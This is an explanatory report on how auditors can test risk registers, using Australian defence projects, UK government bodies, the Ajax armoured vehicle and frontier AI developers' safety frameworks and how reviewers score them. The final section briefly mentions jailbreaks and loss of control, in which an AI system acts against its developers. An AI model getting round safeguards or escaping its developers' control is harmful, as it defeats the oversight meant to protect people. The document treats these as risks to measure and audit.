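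The 50 downgraded and retired entries deserve more attention than the total. "Downgraded" means that Defence now rates the risk or issue medium or lower, and "retired" means that it no longer needs managing. Either change may mean that a mitigation worked, that the event never happened, or that an owner changed the rating because the plan called for it. The totals don't show which. An auditor with access to Defence's records could look for a dated result behind each of the 50 changes, as the auditor did for the missile programme's 34 lowered ratings. Under the report's rules, all 50 entries would have dropped out of the next edition.

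The Auditor-General concluded that nothing had come to her attention to suggest that Defence had departed from the guidelines in preparing the sheets. Because she assessed the sheets against those guidelines, her conclusion supports the claim that Defence described its major risks as required. It gives no assurance that Defence carried out the mitigations or that they worked. The auditors also did not count how many of the 74 risks had no mitigation.

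### The Predict! system and the logs behind the sheets

Defence made Predict! its standard risk management system in May 2020, and all 21 project offices use it. Airservices Australia, the civilian agency that leads the joint CMATS purchase, doesn't use Predict!, so the CMATS office also keeps a separate SharePoint tool with Airservices. Anyone auditing that project's risks would have to reconcile the records in both systems.

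Having every project on one system hasn't made the entries reliable. The auditors found weaknesses in the controls within Predict! during their 2022–23 review. Two years later, the Australian National Audit Office reported that Defence had not addressed them and that they still affected the quality of the data. It listed four further problems:

- All 21 projects had an approved risk management plan, but three couldn't show that they had reviewed it as Defence policy requires.
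- Staff didn't review and update the logs of risks and issues promptly enough to keep them accurate and complete.
- Weak quality control led staff to record issues in inconsistent ways.
- Risks and issues were hard to see while a project was moving into sustainment, the support of equipment already in service.

A mitigation can lose its owner when a programme passes from one office to another. Suppose a shipbuilding team plans to replace a faulty pump on each of six ships, but hands the ships over after fixing two. The acquisition office closes its register, and the support office starts a new one from its own list of concerns. Unless somebody copies the entry across, four ships keep the faulty pump and no open register records the problem.

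The Auditor-General's clean conclusion is consistent with these findings because the two cover different records. The conclusion covers summary sheets that Defence prepared specially, with its own quality checks, and that the auditors reviewed three times. A project can correct an out-of-date risk in the published sheet but leave it uncorrected in Predict!, where managers look for it during the rest of the year, so assurance over the sheets can't replace an audit of the register.

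The auditors also examined contingency logs. Each project has a contingency budget for risks that occur, and the project manager must keep a log of it. Two projects, for Apache helicopters and for a replacement air search radar on ANZAC frigates, had not explicitly matched this log to their risk log. Nine of the 21 projects supplied contingency logs that were out of date or undated. Seven of these logs were more than six months old, the one for the Joint Strike Fighter was more than a year old, and the one for the Peregrine surveillance aircraft had no date.

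The auditors list these as compliance issues right after saying that all 21 projects complied with Defence's policy on contingency funding. This may be because the policy requires a log and restricts how the money is spent, and every project met those terms. But an old log can't show whether the contingency is large enough for the current risks. In the missile programme, managers released $15 million of reserve because one rating had been lowered too early. Managers who don't match a project's two logs could make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

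Checking whether the same project appears in several lists of exceptions can help an auditor decide which register to open first. The Peregrine project was one of the three that couldn't show a review of its risk management plan, and it also had the undated contingency log. Defence had been monitoring it as a "project of interest" since September 2023 because of delays in flight testing. None of this proves that its risks lack mitigations, but it would give an auditor good reason to start with Peregrine's register.

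CMATS was the only one of the 21 projects to report that it didn't have enough money to finish the agreed work, and its 93 months of delay make up almost a quarter of the total across all the projects. The auditors also examined CMATS more directly in a separate performance audit, which gives reasonable assurance, and found Airservices' management of the contract only partly effective. They made five recommendations to Airservices, including one on risk management.

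### Why the Australian report ended

The auditors had access to more information than they could publish. In 2021–22 Defence withheld some information on four projects from publication, saying that its release could damage security, defence or international relations. It did the same for 12 projects the next year, 20 the year after and 19 in 2024–25. Much of the withheld information concerned delivery dates and milestones for new capabilities, and in 2024–25 it also included one major issue on a naval helicopter project. In his foreword to Defence's part of the Australian National Audit Office report, the acting secretary, John Reid, blamed a deteriorating strategic environment and wrote that Defence had given the auditors all the relevant data.

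The Auditor-General, Caralee McLiesh, told the parliamentary committee in December 2025 that these omissions meant the report was no longer fit for purpose. Her letters are in her *Briefing on Senate resolution requesting the ANAO reinstate the Defence Major Projects Report* (2026). She offered a smaller version that might cover only "projects of concern", the troubled projects that a minister oversees. The committee decided not to ask for another edition. The Strategist's *Australia's national auditor moves to keep Defence acquisition accountable* (2026) dates the cancellation to 6 March 2026.

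McLiesh also passed on Defence's advice that the yearly report did less to improve its acquisitions than other audits did. This advice should be treated with caution, because it came from the department under review, which had also withheld the information. McLiesh credits the reports and the committee's inquiries with several improvements, including the adoption of Predict! and more standardised reporting of risks. Even so, a yearly review has limited power to get weak controls fixed if it finds the same weaknesses two years later.

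The Senate asked the audit office to bring the report back urgently. In her reply of 23 April 2026, McLiesh wrote that this would require a new request from the committee and, with her current resources, would mean fewer performance audits. She pointed out that Britain's National Audit Office ended its own report on major defence projects in 2015.

The replacement is a performance audit of how Defence manages its investment in new capabilities. It will give reasonable assurance. The Auditor-General, rather than Defence, will decide what to publish, although she must take account of sensitive information. The auditors plan to use data on more than 100 investments and to publish closer analysis of selected projects. They will measure each project against both its original approval and its latest approved plan. This matters because a project three years behind its original date can be on time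 against a revised one. According to The Strategist, the audit report is expected in March 2027, and McLiesh is considering repeating the audit every two years.

Cost may limit how many projects the auditors can examine closely. According to The Strategist, the performance audit of the Hunter class frigates cost A$850,000, and another, of an army vehicle programme, cost more than A$1 million. At those prices, detailed audits of all 21 projects would cost well over ten times as much as the old review.

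The new audit may also contain less about risk. Its published questions concern governance, decision-making, cost, scope and schedule. The auditors could examine risk management under governance, but the plan doesn't commit them to replacing the list of 74 risks and 34 issues. Unless they do, the Auditor-General will have provided assurance over such lists only in the final edition.

### Known risks and late action in British government

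The British government has put a good deal of effort into recording risks but has been slower to act on them, according to its auditors. The National Audit Office's *Risk management in government*, published on 18 November 2026, assesses how well central government bodies manage risk and take it into account in their decisions. It found that many bodies had strengthened their arrangements, but mostly in their tools, frameworks and processes. Bodies varied widely in how far risk management informed their decisions.

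The auditors also surveyed risk professionals in government. As Infosecurity Magazine reported, 58 per cent said that colleagues usually brought them in too late to shape a decision. Only 47 per cent thought that their organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to take, informed decisions. The survey measured opinions, and specialists in any field may feel that others consult them too late. But the auditors themselves also found few signs that risk professionals' advice had changed a major decision, even though the number of chief risk officers had more than doubled in ten years.

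In June 2026 most departments reported that more than half of their principal risks were outside the limits they had set. A risk can be outside its limit whether or not it has a sound mitigation plan. A department with six of its ten principal risks outside its limits might have a funded and well-run plan for each, or six plans that consist of a few vague words. To find out, an auditor would check each of the six for a dated plan that would bring the risk back within the limit. If there is no such plan, someone with the authority to accept the risk at its present level should have decided to do so.

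Plans also need money. An earlier National Audit Office report, from January 2025, examined the government's ageing computer systems. Vigilance Security Magazine's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* reports that in March 2024 departments had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of 228 such systems, or 53 per cent. Some of the 120 may have had a partly funded plan, so the share with no plan at all could be much lower. Computer Weekly reports that the auditors interviewed officials, including staff at the British Library, between May and October 2024.

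The British Library is the clearest UK example of a recorded risk that turned into an attack. It had identified the danger from outside companies' growing access to its computer systems, but attackers broke in during October 2023, before it had made the changes it planned, according to Infosecurity Magazine's account of the 2026 report. The National Audit Office had already named under-investment in technology and security as a key factor, as Vigilance Security Magazine reported. By March 2024 the library put the costs directly attributable to the attack at £600,000. Two years after the attack it still hadn't fully restored its services, according to Civil Service World's *'Critical gaps persist'*.

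If an auditor had asked in September 2023 only whether the library had recognised the risk and planned a response, the answer would have been yes. It would have been more useful to ask when the changes were due, whether they were funded, and what would protect the library in the meantime. A temporary measure, such as suspending the unused outside accounts, can sometimes reduce a risk while the main work is under way. A burn-down plan that shows no reduction for two years should prompt a search for such a measure.

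The sequence of events shows that the library remained exposed while the plan was unfinished, so a risk rating lowered because of the plan would have been wrong. It doesn't prove that the planned changes would have stopped the attack, since they might have left another way in. Judging that would require tracing the attackers' route and comparing it with what the library intended to change.

### How common missing mitigations are

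The American audits deal more directly with individual register entries. TIGTA's 2019 audit of the US tax service comes closest to counting missing mitigations, because its staff identified which plans were vague or unavailable. But they chose those risks by judgement, so the share that failed can't be generalised to the rest of the register. Accepted risks were the only group they checked in full.

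The Commerce Department's inspector general tested whether officials kept entries up to date. That test does not measure whether an entry contains a mitigation or how good the mitigation is.

GAO reviewed 29 of the Defense Department's IT programmes and compared its own ratings of each programme's overall risk with the department's. Twenty-two programmes had active risk registers and seven, about 24 per cent, did not. The lack of an active register doesn't show that a programme's risks were untreated, since some of the seven may have recorded their mitigations elsewhere. A disagreement about a programme's overall rating doesn't identify untreated risks either, because two reviewers can read the same complete register and rate the programme differently.

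Four of the published results look comparable when they are set side by side.

| Auditor | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TIGTA, 2019 | Accepted risks that had missed their quarterly reviews | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Commerce Department inspector general | Risks past their trigger date with no status update for over three months | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Australian National Audit Office, 2024–25 | Projects whose contingency log was out of date or undated | 9 of 21 (43%) |
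| UK National Audit Office, January 2025 | Ageing IT systems without a fully funded plan to fix them | 120 of 228 (53%) |

These figures count different things (accepted risks, overdue risks, projects and computer systems), so neither their total nor their average would measure anything, and none of them is the share of risks that lack a mitigation. Adding them together would give 159 failures among 281 items, or 57 per cent, with most of the weight on the 228 British computer systems. Averaging the four percentages would give 71 per cent, because 12 American risks would then have as much weight as all 228 systems.

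Even if all four auditors had counted risks, the way they chose them would make the results hard to generalise. The Commerce figure covers only risks that had already passed a critical date, where neglect is easiest to find. The Australian projects were large and were selected under criteria that Parliament's committee had endorsed. They accounted for about 32 per cent of the cost of Defence's acquisitions but only 21 of its 462 individual major projects, and the published lists omit every risk rated medium or low. Owners may take more care over a high risk that Parliament will read about than over an unpublished medium one. If so, a failure rate from the published lists would understate the rate for the rest of the register.

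Auditors also choose many of their subjects because they suspect a problem, which pushes published failure rates in the other direction, upward. Correcting for these two effects requires knowing how large each one is.

The auditors also worked to different criteria, so even identical registers could have produced different failure rates.

An auditor planning a sample can estimate the likely failure rate better from the programme's previous audit than from any of these national figures. If there was no previous audit, the auditor can first test a small random batch of the programme's own entries. Combining the results of different audits would require each auditor to publish the number of open risks, how they chose the sample, the wording of the test, the date of the register, and the number of entries that failed.

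## How a complete register can still mislead

A register can list a treatment, an owner and a date for every risk while the programme grows more dangerous. A serious risk may never have entered the register, or warnings about it may not have reached the person who rates it. Someone may have lowered its rating. The mitigation may consist only of paperwork, or risks listed separately may share one cause. An auditor who checks that every risk has a recorded mitigation will find some of the missing risks, but takes the wording and ratings of the entries as given.

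The British Army's Ajax programme ran into several of these problems, and did so twice.

### Ajax from 2018 to 2021

Ajax is a family of tracked armoured vehicles. The Ministry of Defence ordered 589 of them from General Dynamics at a firm price of £5.522 billion. By December 2021 it had paid £3.167 billion and the Army had received 26 vehicles, according to the National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022). Ripley reports in *Safety warnings on Ajax were not acted upon, UK MoD says* that the vehicles had exposed 310 soldiers to unsafe levels of noise and vibration.

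People close to the vehicles knew about the problem early. In the Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021), David King, the ministry's director of health and safety, traced it to 2018. The Army's trials team began reporting injuries in July 2020. A month later, the Army and Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S), the ministry's procurement body, approved safety documents that let crews begin training, with some limits on how they used the vehicles. The UK Defence Journal lists both dates among the National Audit Office's findings, along with the auditors' conclusion that the Army and DE&S did not share or escalate safety concerns.

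The Army's programme office also wrote a quarterly report on behalf of the senior responsible owner, the official answerable for the whole programme. According to a parliamentary question recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Ajax Vehicles* (2022), these reports did not mention noise and vibration until March 2021. That was about eight months after the first injury reports. The problem may still have been in the programme's risk register. An engineer could have entered it at a low level, with an owner and a mitigation, and nobody reading the quarterly reports would have known.

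*Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review*, by the barrister Clive Sheldon (2023), examines why the information travelled so slowly. Sheldon found that senior people too easily dismissed the views of those on the "shopfloor", some of whom went outside their chain of command to be heard. Staff hesitated to pass on concerns without clear evidence, although Sheldon thought their seniors would have wanted to know anyway. Managers also treated July 2020, the target for the first usable vehicles, as "immovable", which put pressure on everyone below them.

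King's explanation bears more directly on how people rate risks. According to a minister's remarks to Parliament, quoted by Forces News, the Army did not believe it was harming people, especially through vibration, because it tacitly expected soldiers to endure such things. Someone who shares that belief will give vibration a low consequence score in good faith. Sheldon saw no evidence of misconduct and blamed errors of judgement, "optimism bias" (a tendency to expect things to turn out well) and faults in the institution. His terms of reference excluded the technical causes and whether the ministry or its contractors were to blame, so his report is evidence about how information moved, not about why the vehicles shook.

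### The same failure in 2025

The ministry accepted 15 of Sheldon's 24 recommendations and agreed to the other nine in principle, and by November 2023 it said it had completed half, as Markson (2023) reports in *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review*. The completed work included new ways for officials to report safety concerns.

On 5 November 2025 the ministry declared that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, the point at which the Army can first use a new system on operations. The day before, the minister responsible, Luke Pollard, had asked five senior people whether the vehicle was safe: the senior responsible owner, the Chief and Deputy Chief of the General Staff, the Commander of the Field Army and the National Armaments Director. They reassured him that it was. Just over a week later the vehicles took part in an exercise on Salisbury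 Plain, which the Army halted after eight days because 33 soldiers had reported symptoms of noise and vibration injury. Felstead (2026) reports these events in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*.

If the five people who reassured the minister all relied on the same briefings, their reassurances amounted to only one piece of evidence. An auditor who interviews several managers about a risk can also mistake repetition for independent confirmation, and should ask each manager what they have read or seen for themselves.

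Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's Infrastructure and Projects Authority, reviewed the episode for the ministry and published his findings on 30 November 2026. He found that the vehicles had many design and build faults and fell well short of operational needs. LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* quotes passages saying that leaders often disregarded staff concerns. Sheldon had already described many of the shortcomings. The programme's entire leadership had changed since then, so Simcock took their persistence as a sign that the causes were cultural and systemic. Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reports that he found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers. An auditor looking only for dishonesty would therefore probably have cleared the programme.

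The ministry replaced some people and rules during 2026 but did not resolve the engineering problems. It removed the senior responsible owner in January, according to Civil Service World's *‘Angry is an understatement’*. In March a senior DE&S officer told MPs that Ajax raised no safety concerns if crews maintained and operated it as designed, according to Shephard's *UK MoD clears British Army’s Ajax*. In April Army investigators attributed the symptoms to a combination of causes rather than a single mechanism, and the ministry planned a phased restart. By the end of November the Army had resumed limited training.

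The ministry also raised the budget by £2.2 billion, to more than £8 billion. Most of the increase pays for maintenance and support that Pollard said the ministry had always planned. Part will pay for upgrades such as an automatic track tensioner and better crew seating and comfort, but these still have to pass trials.

In the meantime the ministry relied partly on procedure, expecting crews to do maintenance checks every time they stopped the vehicle. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee called this unreasonable in *Drift at the MoD*, since soldiers may have to use Ajax for long periods in combat. A register entry reading "crew checks at every halt", with an owner and a start date, would pass a test for a specific action, but the US safety standard MIL-STD-882E ranks this kind of mitigation last. An auditor could ask to see a crew complete the checks during a realistic exercise, and compare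 injury reports from before and after the checks began.

### Warning signs in a register

None of the signs below proves that a register is misleading, because each can have an innocent explanation.

| What has gone wrong | Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody entered the serious risk | Medical, defect or complaint records describe a problem that has no entry | Another register covers it |
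| Warnings do not reach the person who rates the risk | Months pass between the first report and any change to the entry, or staff go outside their chain of command | Specialists needed the time to confirm the report |
| Someone softened the rating | The wording gets milder between the first draft and the entry, or scores cluster just below the level that needs senior approval | New test results justified the change |
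| The mitigation exists only on paper | Completed actions produced documents, briefings or training, while incidents continue at the same rate | The action is recent and needs time to work |
| Several risks share one cause | The same supplier, test site, software component or assumption recurs across entries | A tested alternative is ready |

The auditor can measure reporting delays by taking 20 incident reports and counting the days until each problem first appeared in the register, and then in a report to senior managers. If the risk board meets monthly, a delay of one or two meetings is ordinary, but a delay like the one on Ajax needs an explanation. The auditor should also ask when risk specialists joined each major decision, because many in British government told the National Audit Office that colleagues usually involved them too late.

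Softened ratings are harder to detect, because a single low score may be an honest judgement. An auditor can hide the scores on 15 entries and ask an engineer from another programme to rate them. Suppose the engineer and the owners disagree on nine, and the owners' rating is lower every time. If a disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. The engineer may be a pessimist, so the result doesn't show who is right, but it gives the auditor good reason to ask for the evidence behind all nine ratings. The test works equally well whether the owners are optimistic or dishonest. On Ajax, both Sheldon and Simcock blamed optimism.

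A shared cause can go unnoticed even if every rating is accurate. In the invented missile programme, suppose that the seeker, the fin motors and the guidance computer each have a 30 per cent chance of arriving late, and that each delay would cost $20 million. If the delays are independent, the chance of all three is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. Now suppose that all three parts use circuit boards from one factory, and that only the closure of that factory would delay them. The chance of losing the full $60 million is then 30 per cent, about eleven times as high.

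The total expected loss is $18 million either way, so a programme that adds up expected losses to set its reserve won't notice the difference. An auditor who reads the entries one at a time won't notice it either. Sorting the register by supplier takes a few minutes, but it works only if the entries name the supplier. It is usually quicker to ask the engineers which single failure would harm the most parts of the programme.

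### Cox's objection to rating grids

Honest risk owners with good information can still produce misleading ratings, because the risk matrix itself can put risks in the wrong order. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He measured the size of a risk as its probability multiplied by its loss, and required only that every risk in the top category be larger than every risk in the bottom one.

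Cox proved that a grid can meet this condition only if no top-category cell shares an edge with a bottom-category cell, so the grid needs a band of middle ratings between them. Two risks directly across a shared edge from each other are almost the same size, but size changes along the edge. A risk just on the "high" side, near the small end of the edge, can therefore be smaller than one just on the "low" side, near the other end.

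The US Defense Department's grid has such a band. If both of its scales ran from 0 to 1 in five equal steps, it would meet Cox's condition, because no low risk could be larger than 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and no high risk could be smaller than 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. But the Department's cost bands are not equal. A cost increase of 1 per cent scores 3 and an increase of 9 per cent scores only one point more. On a programme with a budget of $1 billion, this can happen:

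| | Probability | Cost if it happens | Likelihood, consequence | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 85% | $12 million | 5, 3 | High | $10.2 million |
| Risk B | 18% | $90 million | 1, 4 | Low | $16.2 million |

Risk B is rated low, but its expected loss is about 60 per cent greater than that of the risk rated high. Because of its low rating, it may have no burn-down plan.

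Cox also showed that a grid can do worse than chance when likely events tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. Suppose a two-by-two grid is divided at 0.5 on each scale, and every risk's probability and loss add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.35 gets the lowest rating, although its size (probability times loss) is 0.14. One with a probability of 0.7 and a loss of 0.05 gets a middle rating, although its size is only 0.035. Every middle-rated risk in this example is smaller than every low-rated one, so a manager who used the ratings to choose between them would be wrong every time. Real registers rarely fit this pattern exactly, but many mix frequent minor problems with rare disasters.

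Expected loss isn't the only thing that matters. A manager with a deadline next month may reasonably deal with a near-certain problem first. The 18 per cent is also a guess, and multiplying guesses produces a figure that looks more exact than it is. These are reasons to use a grid for quick sorting and keep the estimates beside it, but they don't justify leaving risk B without a plan because of its colour.

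Cox's result matters most when the auditor chooses which entries to test. A risk with no recorded treatment fails the completeness test whatever its rating. But the missile programme's auditor tested only a sample of the risks rated below high, so a serious risk that the grid had placed among them had a 27 per cent chance of selection. If the register contains probabilities and costs, the auditor can easily correct for this by multiplying them for every entry and adding the entries with the largest results to the group that is tested in full. If the register contains only scores, nobody can check the order of the risks, and the auditor can report that.

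### Power's objection to audit

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made a broader criticism of auditing as it spread through British public life, including hospitals and universities. Auditors can rarely observe directly whether a doctor or a teacher does good work, so they check the organisation's own control systems. The organisation responds by building systems that are easy to check.

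Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways, which he called decoupling and colonisation. In decoupling, the organisation hands the audit to a separate office that produces the records while everyone else carries on as before. In colonisation, staff change their work to suit what auditors look for. In either case, readers can come away from the audit reassured without having learned much about the work.

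An owner who fills in every field of a register passes the audit, while one who writes "we don't know why the crews are ill" and leaves the mitigation blank gets an exception, even though the second entry is more useful to the board. The response to Sheldon's report also fits Power's argument. An official can more easily confirm that a new reporting route exists than that a general listens to what comes through it. The ministry counted half of the recommendations as complete in 2023, and two years later leaders were still disregarding concerns. This doesn't prove that the completed work was a ritual, however. Some of the unfinished recommendations may have been the ones that mattered, and the problems might have taken even longer to surface without the finished ones.

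The best reply to Power is that some easily checked facts are important. In the autumn of 2020, an auditor with no engineering training could have compared the Ajax trials team's injury reports with the next quarterly report and seen that the injuries were missing. The auditor could also have compared the date of the first injury reports with the date of the safety sign-off, and asked whether the people who signed had read those reports. Neither check would have explained the vibration or forced anyone to act, but senior officials would have learned of the injuries several months earlier, while the programme was still deciding whether to prioritise its schedule or its crews' safety.

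Auditors can also change what they reward. They can accept an entry that gives the cause as unknown as a treatment, provided that it names an investigator, sets a date for an answer and states how the programme will protect people until then. An owner who reports that a mitigation has failed and raises the rating again has used the register properly, and auditors can credit this in their report. They can also list the problems that staff had already recorded separately from those that the auditor had to find. If the auditor had to find most of them, the programme has a reporting problem that filling in more fields won't fix.

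## What frontier AI developers record and what the law lets auditors check

An auditor of a missile programme starts by asking for the risk register. Frontier AI developers don't publish one, although some may keep one internally. They publish safety frameworks, system cards and reports on particular models, so an auditor has to assemble the fields of a register from these. State laws have begun to make some of these documents mandatory. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027, and Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028.

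### Where the fields of a register appear

A safety framework ties a developer's safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, compares the frameworks clause by clause in its grading sheets, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not.

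Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers the most extreme catastrophes, and its Frontier Compliance Framework covers the harms that the new laws define. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it reassesses its models against the thresholds and judges the risk that remains after mitigation.

OpenAI divides this work between two reports, both sent to its internal Safety Advisory Group. The capabilities report gives the results of automated tests and, where needed, deeper studies by experts. The group uses it to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The safeguards report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the mitigations, their measured effect, the residual risk and any notable limitations.

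Developers also publish a system card for a new model, describing its capabilities, limitations and test results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), it usually argues that the model can't do the harm, that the mitigations would stop it, or that the model is unlikely to try. Google DeepMind requires a safety case once a model reaches a "Critical Capability Level", at which severe harm becomes a risk.

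The table shows which register fields each document should hold, going by the developers' published descriptions. A particular report may contain more.

| Document | Risk | Owner | Mitigation | Residual risk | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Categories of harm and capability thresholds | Some name a senior post | Planned, often only as examples | How to judge it, but no current level | Varies; Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least yearly |
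| Anthropic's risk reports | Yes | Approvers only | Yes | Yes | New report every three to six months |
| OpenAI's capabilities reports | Capability level in each category | No | No | No | No; tied to each new model |
| OpenAI's safeguards reports | Routes to severe harm | No | Yes, with measured effect | Yes | No |
| System cards | Test results for one model | No | As they stood at release | Sometimes; Anthropic's refer back to the risk report | No |
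| Google DeepMind's safety cases | The threshold reached | No | Yes, as part of the argument | Argued to be acceptable | No fixed date; updated after monitoring |

The owner column has the fewest entries. Meta makes its Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for all risk assessment and mitigation, which is like naming the programme manager as the owner of all 240 missile risks. xAI's framework provides for risk owners, who must mitigate the risks assigned to them, but its mitigations are general, such as safety training and filters, and are not linked to its thresholds.

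Due dates are also scarce. Anthropic issues a new risk report every six months, so an auditor knows when it will next review a risk, but this schedule doesn't show when it will finish a half-built safeguard. Anthropic publishes some of its plans in a "frontier safety roadmap", as public goals rather than hard commitments.

The frameworks are more specific about who may accept a risk. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approves releases, and the chief executive decides whether the risk assessment is adequate. If the case for release rests largely on the argument that Anthropic adds little to a danger competitors already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and a board committee can reverse the leaders' decision. Meta's chief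 AI officer approves releases. Google DeepMind refers only to the "appropriate governance function", and xAI doesn't define who decides. An auditor can therefore check a signature at Anthropic against a named post, as with a missile hazard, but at Google DeepMind would first have to establish which body had the authority at the time.

Suppose the risk is that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. At OpenAI, an auditor could take the threshold from the framework, the test results from the capabilities report, and the mitigations and residual risk from the safeguards report. The auditor would still have to ask for an owner and the due date of any unfinished work. They would also have to confirm that all the documents refer to the same version of the model, because a safeguard tested on one version may fail on the next.

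### A register designed for AI developers

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers keep a risk register that is always up to date and open to all employees, with six fields for each risk. Most of its authors work at SaferAI, a non-profit that applies risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI.

| Field | Contents |
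|---|---|
| Risk owner | The person responsible for managing the risk |
| Risk level | Inherent and residual risk, for the developer's riskiest model |
| Key risk indicators | Measurements that stand in for the risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks |
| Mitigation status and key control indicators | The mitigations, and measurements of how well they work |
| Mapping between the indicators | The control result the developer must achieve at each level of the risk indicator, and the residual risk it should then expect |
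| Action plan | Actions for the short and medium term, with dates, responsibilities and resources |

The mapping has no counterpart in an ordinary defence register. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The developer must then protect the model to "security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent. At that limit, the expected yearly loss from damage of that size is $5 million. The tolerance, the capability threshold and the control threshold depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. If a developer weakens its security while the model's score stays the same, it has accepted more risk, and the register would show this. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such figures are still difficult to estimate for a real model.

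A burn-down plan and this mapping both state in advance what a mitigation should achieve, but they suit different situations. The guidance computer in entry 47 stayed much the same while the programme worked to reduce its risk. An AI developer keeps training more capable models, so its controls have to get stronger to keep risk at the same level. Campos and colleagues want a developer that can't reach the required control threshold to halt development until it can.

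An auditor would want this register to add fields for a review date, the treatment decision and the signature of whoever accepted the residual risk. "Continuously up-to-date" is harder to test than a rule such as a review every 90 days, because an entry that nobody has changed for five months may be neglected or still correct.

If a register records the risk level of the developer's riskiest model, the recorded residual risk falls when the developer withdraws that model, even though no mitigation has improved. If a new model replaces it, the same row contains figures for two different models. Each entry therefore needs the model's name and version.

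The control indicators can also mislead. One suggestion is to count successful jailbreaks each month (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed in March and 5 of 200 succeed in April. An auditor who saw only the count would conclude that the safeguard was improving, because the count halved, but the success rate rose from 1 to 2.5 per cent.

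Among the published frameworks, NVIDIA's describes something fairly close to a register. According to Stelling and colleagues, it refers to a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards" that the company maps to its assets.

### How reviewers scored the published frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, also from SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from Campos and colleagues' proposed framework. One researcher scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, giving more credit for a firm commitment than for a phrase such as "we may consider". The benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, so a low score partly reflects how new risk management is in frontier AI.

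Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Scores for risk treatment ranged from 5 per cent for xAI to 41 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 21.

Companies varied widely in how much detail they gave about their security measures. Amazon scored 74 per cent for nearly three pages that name particular encryption standards, while xAI and Naver scored zero. No company scored above 40 per cent for its safeguards against misuse. The median score was 6 per cent for measures against loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it.

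Two of the gaps would matter a great deal to an auditor. No company showed in its framework that its security measures or misuse safeguards were sufficient to meet the thresholds it had set, and none gave a measurable threshold for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The missile programme's auditor could test the guidance computer because entry 47 required a full vibration run "without a reset", but a framework that promises "robust" safeguards gives an auditor no comparable criterion to test against.

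Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent, because its independent internal audit covers its framework. For external audit, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90 per cent for promising yearly audits of compliance with its framework. Anthropic scored 75 per cent and OpenAI 50. All twelve scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so readers may want to check G42's high marks against the quoted text.

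The Future of Life Institute instead gathered public documents and surveyed nine companies, five of which replied. A panel of seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, weighing the evidence as they saw fit. Risk treatment is one of four topics within the safety frameworks domain and has no grade of its own. In that domain Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The four companies without frameworks received a D− or an F.

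The institute found that Anthropic promises a third-party review about once a year, covering only whether the company followed its main procedures. OpenAI's framework calls for independent audits of security controls for its more dangerous models. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe no audit function. The reviewers also objected that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

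The institute's account contains some minor errors. It describes Anthropic's yearly review as an improvement on earlier commitments, but Stelling and colleagues had already credited the same promise in the May 2025 version of the policy. It also gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in a table and C+ in the text. The C appears to be right, because OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ and was not rounded up to a B−, which starts at 2.7.

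The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the grading. The two reviews therefore do not independently confirm each other, and their findings that audit is weak rest partly on the same quotations.

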